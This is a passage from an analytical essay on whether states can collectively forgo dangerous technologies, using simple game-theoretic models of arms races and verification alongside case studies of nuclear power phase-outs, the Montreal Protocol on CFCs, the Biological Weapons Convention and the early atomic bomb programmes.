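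The determinist's conclusion follows directly only from the prisoner's dilemma. A technology that gives a decisive advantage has a large *l* by definition, but this doesn't settle whether a state is better off as the only owner than if nobody had the technology, or whether a state whose rival owns it is safer getting it too than abstaining.

Fear of a rival may lead people to develop a technology even when the technology itself is seriously dangerous. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines that the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, had found a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and oceans, and that they would have needed another ten years to settle the question. He thinks they might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Hitler would take the risk and become the bomb's only owner.

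The game shows how this could be rational. Suppose that *a* = 8, *l* = 10 and *c* = 4 before anyone knows of the danger, and that the danger then costs every state 10, whoever triggers it. The gain from building alone (*a*) falls to −2, the loss from abstaining while the rival builds (*l*) rises to 20, and the loss when both build (*c*) rises to 14. The difference between *l* and *c* is still 6, so the state should build if it thinks the chance that its rival will build is above 25 per cent. Abstaining protects it from the danger only if its rival abstains too. If the danger threatened only the builder's own territory, *a* would still fall to −2 and *c* would still rise to 14, but *l* would stay at 10. Abstaining would then be better whatever the rival did.

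### Changing the four terms

Governments can try to change each term. The table starts from the example in which sole ownership is a burden and shows how suspicious the state can be before building becomes the better choice.

| Change | a | l | c | Threshold for suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 10 | 4 | 25% |
| Defences halve the exposure | −2 | 5 | 4 | 67% |
| Sole ownership becomes more dangerous | −6 | 10 | 4 | 50% |
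| Shared ownership becomes more dangerous | −2 | 10 | 9 | 67% |

Halving the exposure has such a large effect because the state weighs the difference between *l* and *c*, which falls from 6 to 1. This assumes that the defences help only a state without the technology. If they also cut the shared loss from 4 to 2, the threshold is 40 per cent. An ally's promise of protection can also lower exposure, and a good substitute can lower both *l* and *a*.

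Penalties work best if they fall on every builder. In the prisoner's dilemma with *a* = 5, *l* = 10 and *c* = 4, a penalty of 7 on anyone who builds lowers *a* to −2 and raises *c* to 11, so abstaining is always better. But if only the two rivals are strong enough to punish anyone, neither may be able to punish the other once both have the technology. The penalty then lowers only *a*, and a state will still build if it thinks the probability that its rival will build is above 25 per cent. A threat to attack a rival's facilities before it finishes building is limited in this way.

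Verification lowers *p* without necessarily changing the payoffs. It can also give a state time to respond, which a single-move game leaves out. A state can reasonably wait if it would see its rival start and could catch up before suffering much harm. Electricity, for example, changed armed forces gradually, largely through the industries that supplied them. Waiting is much more dangerous when a technology gives its owner an overwhelming lead within months.

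### Many possible builders

If each of *n* actors has an independent 5 per cent chance of developing the technology, the chance that at least one develops it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 40 per cent for ten actors and 92 per cent for fifty. To keep the chance below 10 per cent with fifty actors, each actor's chance would have to be no more than about 0.2 per cent.

The number of rivals also affects each state's own decision, because *p* is now the chance that any of them will build. Take again the state that builds if its suspicion exceeds 25 per cent. Five rivals with a 5 per cent chance each give a suspicion of 23 per cent, and six give 26 per cent. The sixth rival tips the balance, although none of the six has become more aggressive. If the others make the same calculation, they will build too, and 5 per cent is no longer a good estimate for any of them. With the exposure cut from 10 to 5, it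 would take 22 such rivals to have this effect. (These figures treat several hostile owners as no worse than one.)

The actors' decisions are linked, because one war scare can influence many of them at once. Suppose that each of fifty actors has a 1 per cent chance of building in calm times and a 41 per cent chance in a crisis, and that the chance of a crisis is 10 per cent. Each actor's overall chance of building is still 5 per cent, but the chance that at least one builds is 46 per cent, rather than the 92 per cent it would be if they decided independently. The chance is lower because most of the building would happen in the same crisis.

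The simple formula can therefore greatly exaggerate the risk. It can also understate the risk if people estimate each actor's chance in calm times and a crisis follows. Preventing a crisis that would make everybody reconsider may do more to keep a technology undeveloped than persuading one more reluctant state to abstain.

### When inspections are dangerous

If suspicion drives states to build weapons, they could allow each other to inspect their military sites. They seldom do, even though armed forces cost the world about 2.2 per cent of its output in 2016. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because inspectors who can confirm that a military base has no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

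In one model, a state may arm secretly while another offers it concessions for not arming. In each period, an attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, monitoring detects it with probability τ. Successful arming is immediately obvious, so cheating is discovered with probability λ + τ(1−λ). For a deal to hold, this probability times the reward the cheater would lose must be at least as large as the expected gain from arming minus its cost.

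Suppose the reward is worth 20 to a state and success in building a weapon is worth 50. An attempt lowers the state's payoff by 1 and has a 10 per cent chance of success. If future payoffs count as much as present ones, an attempt has an expected gain of 4, and monitoring can deter it with an 11 per cent chance of catching a failed attempt. If success is worth 150, that chance has to be 67 per cent. Weapons that change the balance of power more, or that states can build faster, therefore require better monitoring.

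Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring reveals only whether a state is arming, a deal is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. If monitoring is perfect and one side breaks the deal, the other finds out at once and responds as it would have without a deal. It has lost nothing by agreeing, and until then both sides save the cost of arming. This works even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each state can make its restraint depend on what it sees the other doing.

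Monitoring usually reveals more than whether a state is complying, so a state can safely accept only so much of it. If inspections expose too many of its weaknesses, a rival may prefer to attack or to arm itself instead of keeping the deal. No agreement is possible when one side needs more openness to be reassured than the other can safely allow.

Coe and Vaynman attribute the failure to reach a deal with Iraq to the danger that inspections posed to Saddam Hussein's own security. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections, and the United States invaded in 2003. In those years the United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that hid the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspectors could hardly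 investigate one without learning about the other. High-level American officials took his resistance as evidence that he had something to hide. They were partly right about his intentions, because Iraq planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, so any deal would have needed lasting inspections.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They reached no such agreement on armies or aircraft. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so limits would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed its low stocks of war material, which might have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

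The United States and the Soviet Union got around the problem in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections at any time and place, but their own government decided it could not accept them either. They later proposed a sensor at a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Soviet leadership concluded that inspections would embarrass its military more than weaken it.

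The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of world military spending over the past two centuries, but fear of inspections did not necessarily cause all of that spending. Governments may also have expected to win a race, or refused a deal for domestic reasons and then used espionage as an excuse. Still, the documents Coe and Vaynman quote show that officials in several countries took the risk seriously in private discussions.

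Getting every state to forgo a technology is an especially demanding kind of arms control because the limit is zero. One hidden weapon matters much more when other states have none than when each has a hundred. Monitoring also has to be more intrusive if the technology is small, quick to produce or similar to civilian equipment. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points to the further difficulty that states do not want an agreement to limit civilian uses.

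A ban is easier to monitor when it covers something large, slow and hard to disguise. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear weapons with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Production requires a few large plants, whereas inspectors looking for bomb-making might have to visit many military bases. A technology that is nearly impossible to monitor at one stage can therefore be fairly easy to monitor at another.

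In a later book, Vaynman argues that arms control can also become possible when a change of leader or social unrest makes states uncertain about a rival. States that used to rely on informal understandings may then want a lightly monitored agreement as a precaution, and states that used to expect deception may risk one with intensive verification. The missile treaty fits this pattern, since the successful negotiations began in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev came to power.

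### A world without a common authority

States have to monitor and punish each other partly because no authority above them can do it. Bostrom calls the present state of the world the "semi-anarchic default condition", which he defines by three features. Governments cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law. States have no reliable way to solve coordination problems among themselves, especially when national security is at stake. And people and states have a wide range of motives, with many pursuing money, power or status and a few willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

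Who can build the technology determines which of these features matters most. If only a few large states can, the main obstacle is the lack of global governance, and the two-rival game is a reasonable starting point. If a million people could build it at home, penalties and reassurance would not be enough, because even if only one in 100,000 wanted to cause mass destruction, ten people would.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its present condition of limited policing and global governance. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. He sees little hope in giving up technological development altogether, since inventive activity would have to stop almost everywhere, and the resulting stagnation could itself be an existential catastrophe.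 He thinks a general solution would require much stronger policing and global governance, including constant surveillance of the whole world to guard against inventions that let individuals kill millions.

An authority with these powers would itself have a decisive advantage over everyone else. No rival state could restrain it, and its critics would have no other country to flee to. If it became corrupt or oppressive, its surveillance would help it find anyone who tried to change it. States would also have a strong reason to fight for control of it, and that fight could be as dangerous as the technology the authority was meant to prevent.

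Bostrom acknowledges reasonable objections to changes as drastic as a world government, but replies that people who value national sovereignty may still prefer one to something as terrible as a nuclear holocaust. This is persuasive if a holocaust is otherwise nearly certain. But if the chance of a holocaust is 5 per cent, and a world government has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, the choice depends on how bad each outcome would be. Nobody can estimate either probability with much confidence.

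For a particular technology, states may not have to make this choice. Bostrom thinks narrower measures can give partial protection. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA for customers, instead of DNA synthesis machines being sold to anyone. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that inspects both sides and tells each only whether the other is complying. Both sides would have to trust it to keep their secrets, but it would need far less power than a world government. Whether such a body is enough depends on how easily states can hide the technology and how much they would gain from cheating.

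## When does a substitute make a technology easy to give up?

A state has less reason to cheat on a ban if it can get much the same thing by permitted means. Barnett and colleagues have in mind substitutes that "work about as well for nearly as cheap". Nuclear power, ozone-depleting chemicals and biological weapons help to test whether control is easy with such a substitute and fails without one. People already had all three, and giving up a technology may be harder than never developing it, because factories, jobs and habits already depend on it.

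### How to measure a substitute in advance

A substitute has to do the same job, but it doesn't have to work the same way. A pump spray can replace an aerosol can even though it contains no propellant gas. Many technologies do several jobs, and a substitute may do only one of them well. A coal plant can replace the electricity from a nuclear plant, but running it wouldn't give a country experience that would help it build a bomb.

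"About as well" and "nearly as cheap" are vague enough for hindsight to affect how we apply them, so we have to judge a substitute, like an advantage, by what people knew at the time. We would need to know what share of the original's job the substitute does, how their costs compare, and how long users would need to switch.

Suppose the job is worth V a year, the original technology costs C, and the substitute costs K and does a fraction r of the job. Once the substitute is available, the yearly loss from giving up the original is

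(1 − r)V + (K − C)

With V = 100, C = 20, K = 25 and r = 0.9, users who switch to the substitute lose 15 a year out of a net benefit of 80. But if the substitute is five years away and they have to stop using the technology at once, they lose the full 80 a year until it arrives, and 475 in total over ten years. If they can keep using the technology until the substitute is ready, they lose only 75 over the same ten years. The timetable of a ban can therefore matter more than the quality of the substitute.

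The performance ratio is harder to interpret when states are rivals. A refrigerator with 90 per cent of the original's efficiency still keeps milk cold, but a fighter aircraft that falls short by the same margin may lose most of its fights. The ratio then has to measure how well a state could hold its position with the substitute.

### Nuclear power

France and Italy both import most of their fuel, but they made opposite decisions about nuclear power. France embraced it after the 1973 oil crisis and came to get about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors. Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and by 1990 Italy had closed all four of its plants. A government elected in 2008 called this a mistake that had cost more than €50 billion, but in 2011 94 per cent of voters rejected its plan for new reactors. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological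 Temptation* (2023) describes both histories. Both countries could buy coal and gas on the same world market, so having a substitute made it possible to refuse nuclear power but didn't determine whether they would.

The best estimates of what a country loses by giving up a technology that has a substitute come from Germany, which got about a quarter of its electricity from seventeen nuclear reactors before the Fukushima accident in March 2011. It closed eight of them that year and the last in 2023. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) used hourly data and a machine-learning model to estimate how much each power plant would have produced if the reactors closed by 2017 had kept running. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity.

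A working paper by Jarvis and colleagues put the cost to society of Germany's nuclear phase-out at $12 billion a year. The published version (2022) lowered this to between €3 billion and €8 billion, most of it from deaths caused by air pollution. A widely repeated figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year comes from the working paper, so it may also be too high. Jarvis and colleagues still conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. The cost would be lower if the phase-out also led Germany to build wind and solar power faster.

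The United States never banned nuclear power, but its regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. To estimate what Americans lost, AI Impacts starts from a cost of $150 per megawatt-hour, of which $120 is construction. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter as much, which would cut construction to $30 and the total to $60. From this and a lower estimate by another author, AI Impacts assumes that nuclear power could have been $20 cheaper than coal and about as cheap as gas.

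Replacing coal with reactors for a fifth of American electricity, or 800 terawatt-hours a year, would have saved $16 billion a year, when total electricity sales were about $400 billion. The effect on health would have been larger. Generating that much electricity causes about 20,000 deaths a year with coal (25 per terawatt-hour), 2,400 with gas (3 per terawatt-hour) and 24 with nuclear power (0.03 per terawatt-hour).

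The money estimate assumes that Americans could have built reactors as cheaply as Koreans, which is doubtful. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually opposes regulation, thinks nuclear power is still expensive and its costs probably outweigh its benefits as a source of carbon-free energy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes large reactors as financially very risky, especially in the West.

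But today's prices are a poor guide to how good the substitutes were when the restrictions began. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, nuclear plants at first became cheaper as companies built more of them. From about 1970, regulation and protests led companies to build fewer plants, so they learned less about building them cheaply. Restricting nuclear power therefore widened the cost gap between it and its substitutes, which people now cite to explain the restriction.

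Coal was a close substitute for nuclear power as a source of electricity, but its smoke harmed the people who breathed it. The premise of Barnett and colleagues fits nuclear power only if that harm is ignored. In practice it counted for little, and 81 per cent of Germans supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey. Even the highest published estimate of the cost, €8 billion, was about a quarter of 1 per cent of Germany's yearly output, and no rival was waiting to exploit the loss. A technology can therefore be easy to give up even when the substitute is much worse, as long as the harm is spread thinly and few people connect it with the decision.

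### Did the ozone treaty find its substitutes or create them?

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable, non-toxic and non-flammable. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and cleaning solvents. In 1974 two chemists showed that CFCs might destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve the use of CFCs by 1998, and amendments in 1990 and 1992 required a complete phase-out. Production and consumption fell by more than 80 per cent within a decade.

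If good substitutes were ready in 1987, the treaty is another easy case. Whether they were ready depends on what people used the CFCs for. The table combines the history in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) with company officials' 1988 statements in the Los Angeles Times article *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

| Use of CFCs | Main substitute | Performance | Cost | Time to switch |
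|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spray cans | Pump sprays | Good for many products | Little or no extra | Almost none |
| Food-packaging foam | A related chemical already in production | Good for this use | Among the cheapest of the new chemicals | Short, after safety approval |
| Refrigeration | New chemicals known from the laboratory | Promising but not fully tested | Two to five times as much | At least five years |

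Governments acted first where switching was easy. The United States, Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries banned CFC sprays in the late 1970s, without waiting for a treaty. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed freezing the other uses, where switching was harder, and industry blocked the proposal. The chemicals and the suspected danger were the same in both cases, so the different outcomes are good evidence that substitutes make control easier.

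Historians disagree about how advanced the substitutes for CFCs in refrigeration were. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had identified the leading replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site. Maxwell and Briscoe, in *There's money in the air*, argue that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that regulation offered DuPont a better market for new chemicals. On this view, the treaty mostly gave the industry what it already wanted.

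Dugoua replies that the industry had known the molecules for decades but hadn't turned them into products. Companies still had to learn whether the chemicals were toxic, make them cheaply in large quantities and redesign equipment to use them. They started this research in the late 1970s but dropped it around 1981 because they expected the substitutes to be expensive and saw little sign that regulation was coming.

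To see whether the treaty revived this work, Dugoua counted the American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of fourteen possible substitutes. The numbers were low before 1987 and rose steeply afterwards. She compared them with mentions of other industrial chemicals that had similar uses but were unrelated to ozone. By this comparison, the treaty increased patents by about 400 per cent and articles by about 500 per cent. A second method, which used a weighted mix of the other chemicals to get a closer match, gave increases of 135 per cent for patents and 180 per cent for articles.

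Dugoua found that patenting rose gradually after governments signed. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, they would have rushed to patent them right away. She found a similar rise for chemicals that did not go into consumer goods, so pressure from shoppers probably wasn't the main cause.

Her study can't fully separate the treaty's effect from that of other events. Scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 and attributed it to CFCs in March 1988, and companies may have expected national laws even without a treaty. She also took most of her fourteen chemicals from a December 1988 report, when researchers already knew which ones looked promising. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the abandoned research programmes and the slow rise in patents make it hard to believe that the products were ready in 1987.

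Substitutes for CFCs came fairly soon. In the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, a company manager said that toxicity testing and building new plants would take about five years. ACHR News' *Still developing environmentally safer refrigerants* reports that DuPont sold its first new refrigerants in 1991 and made eight blends by the end of 1994. Some demanding users also managed to switch. *Benefits of the CFC Phaseout*, an American government page, gives the example of a military repair centre that had used more than two million pounds of CFC solvents a year to clean missile guidance systems.

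The cost gap was also a smaller obstacle than it seemed. If the refrigerant makes up 1 per cent of a refrigerator's price, a substitute that costs five times as much raises that price by only 4 per cent.

### Why countries joined

Each country had a reason to let the others pay for protecting the ozone layer. The economist Scott Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, explains how the Montreal Protocol changed this. Members could not trade CFCs, or products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. The treaty limited each member's consumption as well as its production, so a member could not close its own factories and import CFCs instead. From 1990, rich members paid poorer members' extra costs of complying.

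In the game with two rivals, the trade ban lowers the sole gain, which here is what a country earns by making CFCs while others stop. The ban also becomes stronger as more countries join the treaty. An outsider can still sell to half of the world market when members make up the other half, but to only a tenth when they make up 90 per cent. Members never had to carry out their threat to ban trade. Barrett thinks the threat was credible because members had their own interest in keeping production from moving to countries outside the treaty.

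He warns against treating the CFC case as typical. The damage from ozone loss was large, the cost of switching was modest, and the companies that made CFCs were best placed to make the replacements. A ban usually gives those who lose from it a strong reason to fight it, but here the companies with the most to lose could also gain the most by selling the replacements.

The treaty also encouraged companies to invent more substitutes. In Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), Barrett describes a panel of experts from industry and government who advised members on which chemicals they could replace. Once the panel had identified an alternative, members could phase out the old chemical. Companies could therefore expect a new substitute to lead to a ban on the chemical it replaced, which would create customers for the substitute.

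Dugoua uses this to answer a standard objection, that countries sign only treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. Suppose governments will accept a cost of up to 10. Halving the use of a chemical costs 8, and eliminating the rest costs 30, so they will agree only to halve it. But if that agreement leads companies to do research that cuts the cost of eliminating the rest to 9, governments will agree to that too. A modest treaty can lead to a ban that no one would have signed at the start, provided the first step is binding.

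Methyl bromide, a pesticide used on farmland, was harder to phase out under the same treaty. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out versus the delayed methyl bromide phase-out* links the delay to a lack of economic incentives in the United States to stop using it, and to exemptions that increasingly protected the market position of particular users. Even CFCs did not disappear completely. In 2019, scientists traced new emissions of one CFC to eastern China, where substitutes had been on sale for years.

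### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He did not make this conditional on the Soviet Union doing the same. An important reason was that the United States had nuclear weapons. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that if anyone used germs against the United States, it would respond with nuclear weapons. His advisers also doubted that biological weapons would be useful in war, and worried that American research would show poorer states a cheap way to kill on a large scale.

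The United States already had nuclear weapons, which deterred attack at least as well as biological weapons did and cost nothing extra. The game helps explain why Nixon could give up biological weapons unilaterally. Nuclear weapons kept America's exposure low even if only the Soviet Union had biological weapons, so he had little need to know what Moscow would do.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate it and then secretly expanded its own programme, partly under the cover of a civilian organisation. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President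 Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. AI Impacts calls the programme the best example of a government doing in secret what most people consider unethical.

The Soviet Union had the same substitute for biological weapons as the United States, a huge nuclear arsenal, so the substitute can't explain why only the United States stopped. Several other factors may explain the difference. Some Soviet officials reportedly assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Military planners may have wanted biological weapons for more than deterrence, in which case nuclear weapons would have been only a partial substitute. The institutes involved had budgets and careers to protect. Cheating was also unlikely to be punished, because nobody had the right to inspect. CFC producers outside the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, stood to lose most of their customers.

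In its 2024 compliance report, the US State Department assessed that Russia and North Korea had offensive biological weapons programmes. Russia denies having one. Outsiders can't check the intelligence behind the assessment, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors who could settle the matter. If the assessment is right, it is further evidence that a substitute is not enough to make a country give up a weapon, since both countries have nuclear weapons.

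The United States went without biological weapons for two decades while the Soviet Union, its main rival, built them, and the United States did not lose its strategic position. This supports the idea that nuclear weapons were a good substitute for biological weapons as a deterrent. It also means that biological weapons did not give the Soviet Union a decisive advantage, so the case can't show how a state would behave if they had.

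### Making a substitute on purpose

Barnett and colleagues treat substitutes as something people either have or lack. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Luke Drago objects that people can create them. He calls for differential technological development, which means speeding up safer technologies relative to more dangerous ones. He hopes this approach could one day allow limited AI tools to replace autonomous AI. Like the founders of Mechanize, he has a commercial interest in the question, because his company builds the kind of AI he recommends.

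Drago's main example is renewable energy. Fossil fuels once had no good substitute, but governments and investors supported wind and solar power before either could compete. He says renewables now match fossil fuels on cost and provide close to half of all electricity.

He is broadly right about cost. AI Impacts quotes a 2020 estimate for the United States in which electricity from new onshore wind farms cost $26 to $54 per megawatt-hour and from large solar plants $29 to $42, compared with $65 to $159 for coal and $44 to $73 for gas. These figures exclude the cost of supplying power when there is no wind or sun.

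But his figure for electricity is too high for the world as a whole. Renewables produced about a third of the world's electricity in 2024, and much of that came from hydropower, which is much older than the policies he describes. Wind and solar together produced about 15 per cent. "Close to half" is nearer to renewables' share of generating capacity, which is what all plants could produce at full power. Their share of actual production is much lower because solar panels produce nothing at night. According to Jarvis and colleagues, renewables in Germany rose from 30 to 52 per cent of capacity between 2010 and 2017, while electricity production from coal stayed roughly constant.

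It is hard to say how much of the success came from policy and how much from falling costs, because policy caused part of the fall. Wind and solar power have become cheaper fairly steadily as companies produced more equipment. If the cost of a new technology falls by 20 per cent each time total production doubles, and it starts out four times as expensive as the old one, it needs a little over six doublings to catch up. Total production then has to grow about 74-fold. Somebody has to buy that equipment while it is still more expensive, and subsidies are one way to get them to do so. Once the costs are equal, ordinary customers can buy it without subsidies. Policy is therefore most important early on, although private research and cheaper manufacturing also helped.

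Drago also argues that the worse a technology's side effects are, the bigger the market for a replacement. This holds only if the people harmed can pay for the replacement or make somebody else pay. The market did not produce new refrigerants in 1981, when the danger to the ozone layer was already known, and companies resumed serious work on them only when they expected governments to restrict CFCs.

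Creating a substitute can also take a long time. Bell Labs demonstrated a practical solar cell in 1954, but solar power took more than half a century to compete with coal. Even with a competitive substitute, the world has not yet given up fossil fuels, which still produced more than half of its electricity in 2024.

### Is a substitute necessary?

A substitute isn't enough to make a country give up a technology. The Soviet Union had a substitute for biological weapons but built them anyway, and France chose nuclear power although it could have bought coal.

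People can also commit to a ban before a substitute is ready. In 1987 nobody could have replaced CFCs in refrigerators at a similar cost, yet governments agreed to halve CFC use. But they had good reason to expect a substitute within a few years, and the treaty let people keep using CFCs in the meantime. None of these cases shows people giving up something valuable with no substitute in prospect, so they don't refute Barnett and colleagues' claim that control would then fail. They don't support it either, because that would require cases where people seriously tried to control a technology without a substitute.

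A technology that gives a decisive advantage has, almost by definition, no good substitute. If a state could get most of the advantage in another way, it could hold its position without the technology, and the advantage would not be decisive. But somebody may create a substitute before the technology arrives. The substitute would not have to do everything the technology does. A state that mainly fears a rival needs only protection, which could come from better defences or, for a state without nuclear weapons, from an ally that has them. Protection would not satisfy a state that wants to dominate others.

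## Could the first nuclear powers have held back?

Barnett and colleagues call nuclear weapons the true test of whether humanity can control a technology. Governments faced that test twice, when they decided to build the atomic bomb in the early 1940s and the hydrogen bomb around 1950. Each time, all the countries able to build the weapon could in principle have agreed not to build it. Whether they could have done so in practice depends largely on what they believed about each other, and some of their most important beliefs were false.

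### The wartime programmes

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that they had split uranium atoms. This splitting, called fission, releases energy and neutrons, which can split more atoms in a chain reaction. Physicists in many countries read about the discovery within weeks, and some soon thought of a bomb. War began in Europe the following September. Five countries looked into the bomb during the war, but only one made a large effort to build one.

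| Country | Effort (approximate) | Position by mid-1945 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $2 billion, and 125,000 workers at the peak | Tested a bomb in July and used two in August |
| Britain | Concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, then joined the American project | Had scientists working at Los Alamos |
| Germany | Fewer than 100 scientists, and about a thousandth of American spending | Had no working reactor |
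| Soviet Union | One main laboratory, with fewer than 100 staff in 1944 | Was still doing research |
| Japan | Two small projects, one for the army and one for the navy | Was still doing laboratory experiments |

Franck, Hughes and colleagues acknowledged in *The Franck Report* (1945) that fear of Germany was the main reason American scientists pushed for such a large project. The scientists had lived "in constant apprehension" of German progress until the last day of the war in Europe. The philosopher Bertrand Russell recalled in *Has man a future?* that British and American scientists were astonished to learn afterwards that the Germans had been nowhere near success.

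It was reasonable for the United States to act on its fear of a German bomb, even though the fear was mistaken. Suppose building the bomb would leave the United States 2 worse off than not building it if Germany abstained, but 50 better off if Germany built one. In the terms of the earlier game, *a* is −2 and *l* − *c* is 50, so building is better once the suspected chance of a German bomb exceeds about 4 per cent. German scientists had discovered fission, and nobody in Washington could have put the chance that low in 1941.

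The Germans made the opposite mistake. In 1942 their army concluded that nobody could finish a bomb in time to affect the war, and it gave up control of the project. Experts advising the Japanese navy thought that even the United States would probably not finish one in time. Germany and Japan therefore held back partly because they believed their enemies would not succeed, which is a poor basis for lasting restraint.

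In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found German papers in Strasbourg and concluded from them that Germany had no bomb. The American project had begun as protection against a German bomb, but Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left Los Alamos because that reason was gone. By then American leaders wanted the bomb because it might end the war with Japan and would strengthen their position against the Soviet Union.

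### Would anyone have built the bomb in peacetime?

One view is that the war affected only when the bomb was built. The physics was public, and British scientists had shown that a bomb was feasible before the United States entered the war. Franck and colleagues thought that Russian scientists had understood the basic facts by 1940 and could repeat the American work within a few years. Reactors built for electricity or submarines would also have made a bomb cheaper, because they provide much of the equipment needed to make plutonium, one of the two main bomb materials.

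The other view is that without the war, the cost would have deterred everyone for a long time. The American project cost more than the country had spent on its army and navy in 1939, and nobody knew until late on whether it would work. Few governments would take that risk in peacetime.

Stalin's behaviour supports this second view. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics and correctly inferred that there was a secret project. He wrote to Stalin about it in April 1942, according to a review in The New York Review of Books. Soviet intelligence also obtained the British study. Yet Stalin was reluctant and approved only a small project. He ordered a crash programme after the destruction of Hiroshima, according to the Publishers Weekly review of *Stalin and the Bomb* by the historian David Holloway. One of the "what if"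 questions in Holloway's book is what would have happened if Stalin had listened to his spies earlier (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995).

So even a government with spies inside the Manhattan Project did not commit to building a bomb until it saw that one worked. The Soviet Union was fighting for survival and had little to spare, so its delay is imperfect evidence of how governments behave in peacetime. But other governments would have had less information and, in peacetime, less fear. Without the war, the bomb would plausibly have come ten or twenty years later.

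To forgo the bomb altogether, every capable state would have had to keep abstaining as reactors spread and the cost of a bomb fell, which would probably have required an agreement. An agreement would at least have been easier to discuss in peacetime, while physicists still published their results and governments could see roughly what others knew. By 1941 no such discussion was possible, because nobody could have trusted Hitler to keep his word.

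### The Franck Report and the Baruch Plan

Seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory signed the Franck Report on 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first test. It was too late for the United States to forgo the bomb, but they hoped to stop an arms race. The report proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. America could then offer to renounce the weapon if other nations joined in supervising it. The report warned that a surprise attack on Japan would make such an offer hard to believe.

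The scientists also thought that if an agreement was unlikely, the United States should not even demonstrate the bomb, because the arms race would then start in earnest by the next morning. Other countries would enter the race more reluctantly if they had to guess whether the weapon worked. The scientists expected rivals to need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the first Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima.

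The scientists suggested controlling nuclear weapons by rationing uranium ore so that no country could produce bomb material on a large scale, though this would also have prevented nuclear power. Or inspectors could keep track of every pound of uranium mined. They insisted that no country could stake its existence on other countries' signatures. Besides such controls, the only effective protection they could think of was to scatter America's cities and industries so widely that no area of 500 square miles would be worth attacking.

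The Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb, had already recommended using it without warning. It reaffirmed that recommendation on 21 June, according to Wikipedia's article *Franck Report*. Secretary of War Henry Stimson and his advisers, including Los Alamos director J. Robert Oppenheimer, found the Franck Report unpersuasive, according to Arms Control Wonk (2011).

Franck and colleagues were probably right that seeing the bomb work would matter more to other governments than hearing about it, since Stalin had known of the project for years before he made the bomb a priority. But this is also a problem for the island demonstration they proposed, which would have shown him that the bomb worked. The demonstration might have seemed less threatening than Hiroshima. Holloway said in an interview reproduced in American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima* that Stalin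 regarded Hiroshima as directed against the Soviet Union.

The United States did propose international control the next year. A group led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who later chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, recommended an international authority that would own the materials and plants needed for atomic weapons. The group relied on ownership more than inspections because, if only the authority could run a uranium plant, anyone else running one would be breaking the rules, whatever they said it was for. Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, added "immediate and certain" punishment for violations, which no member of the Security Council could veto, and presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946.

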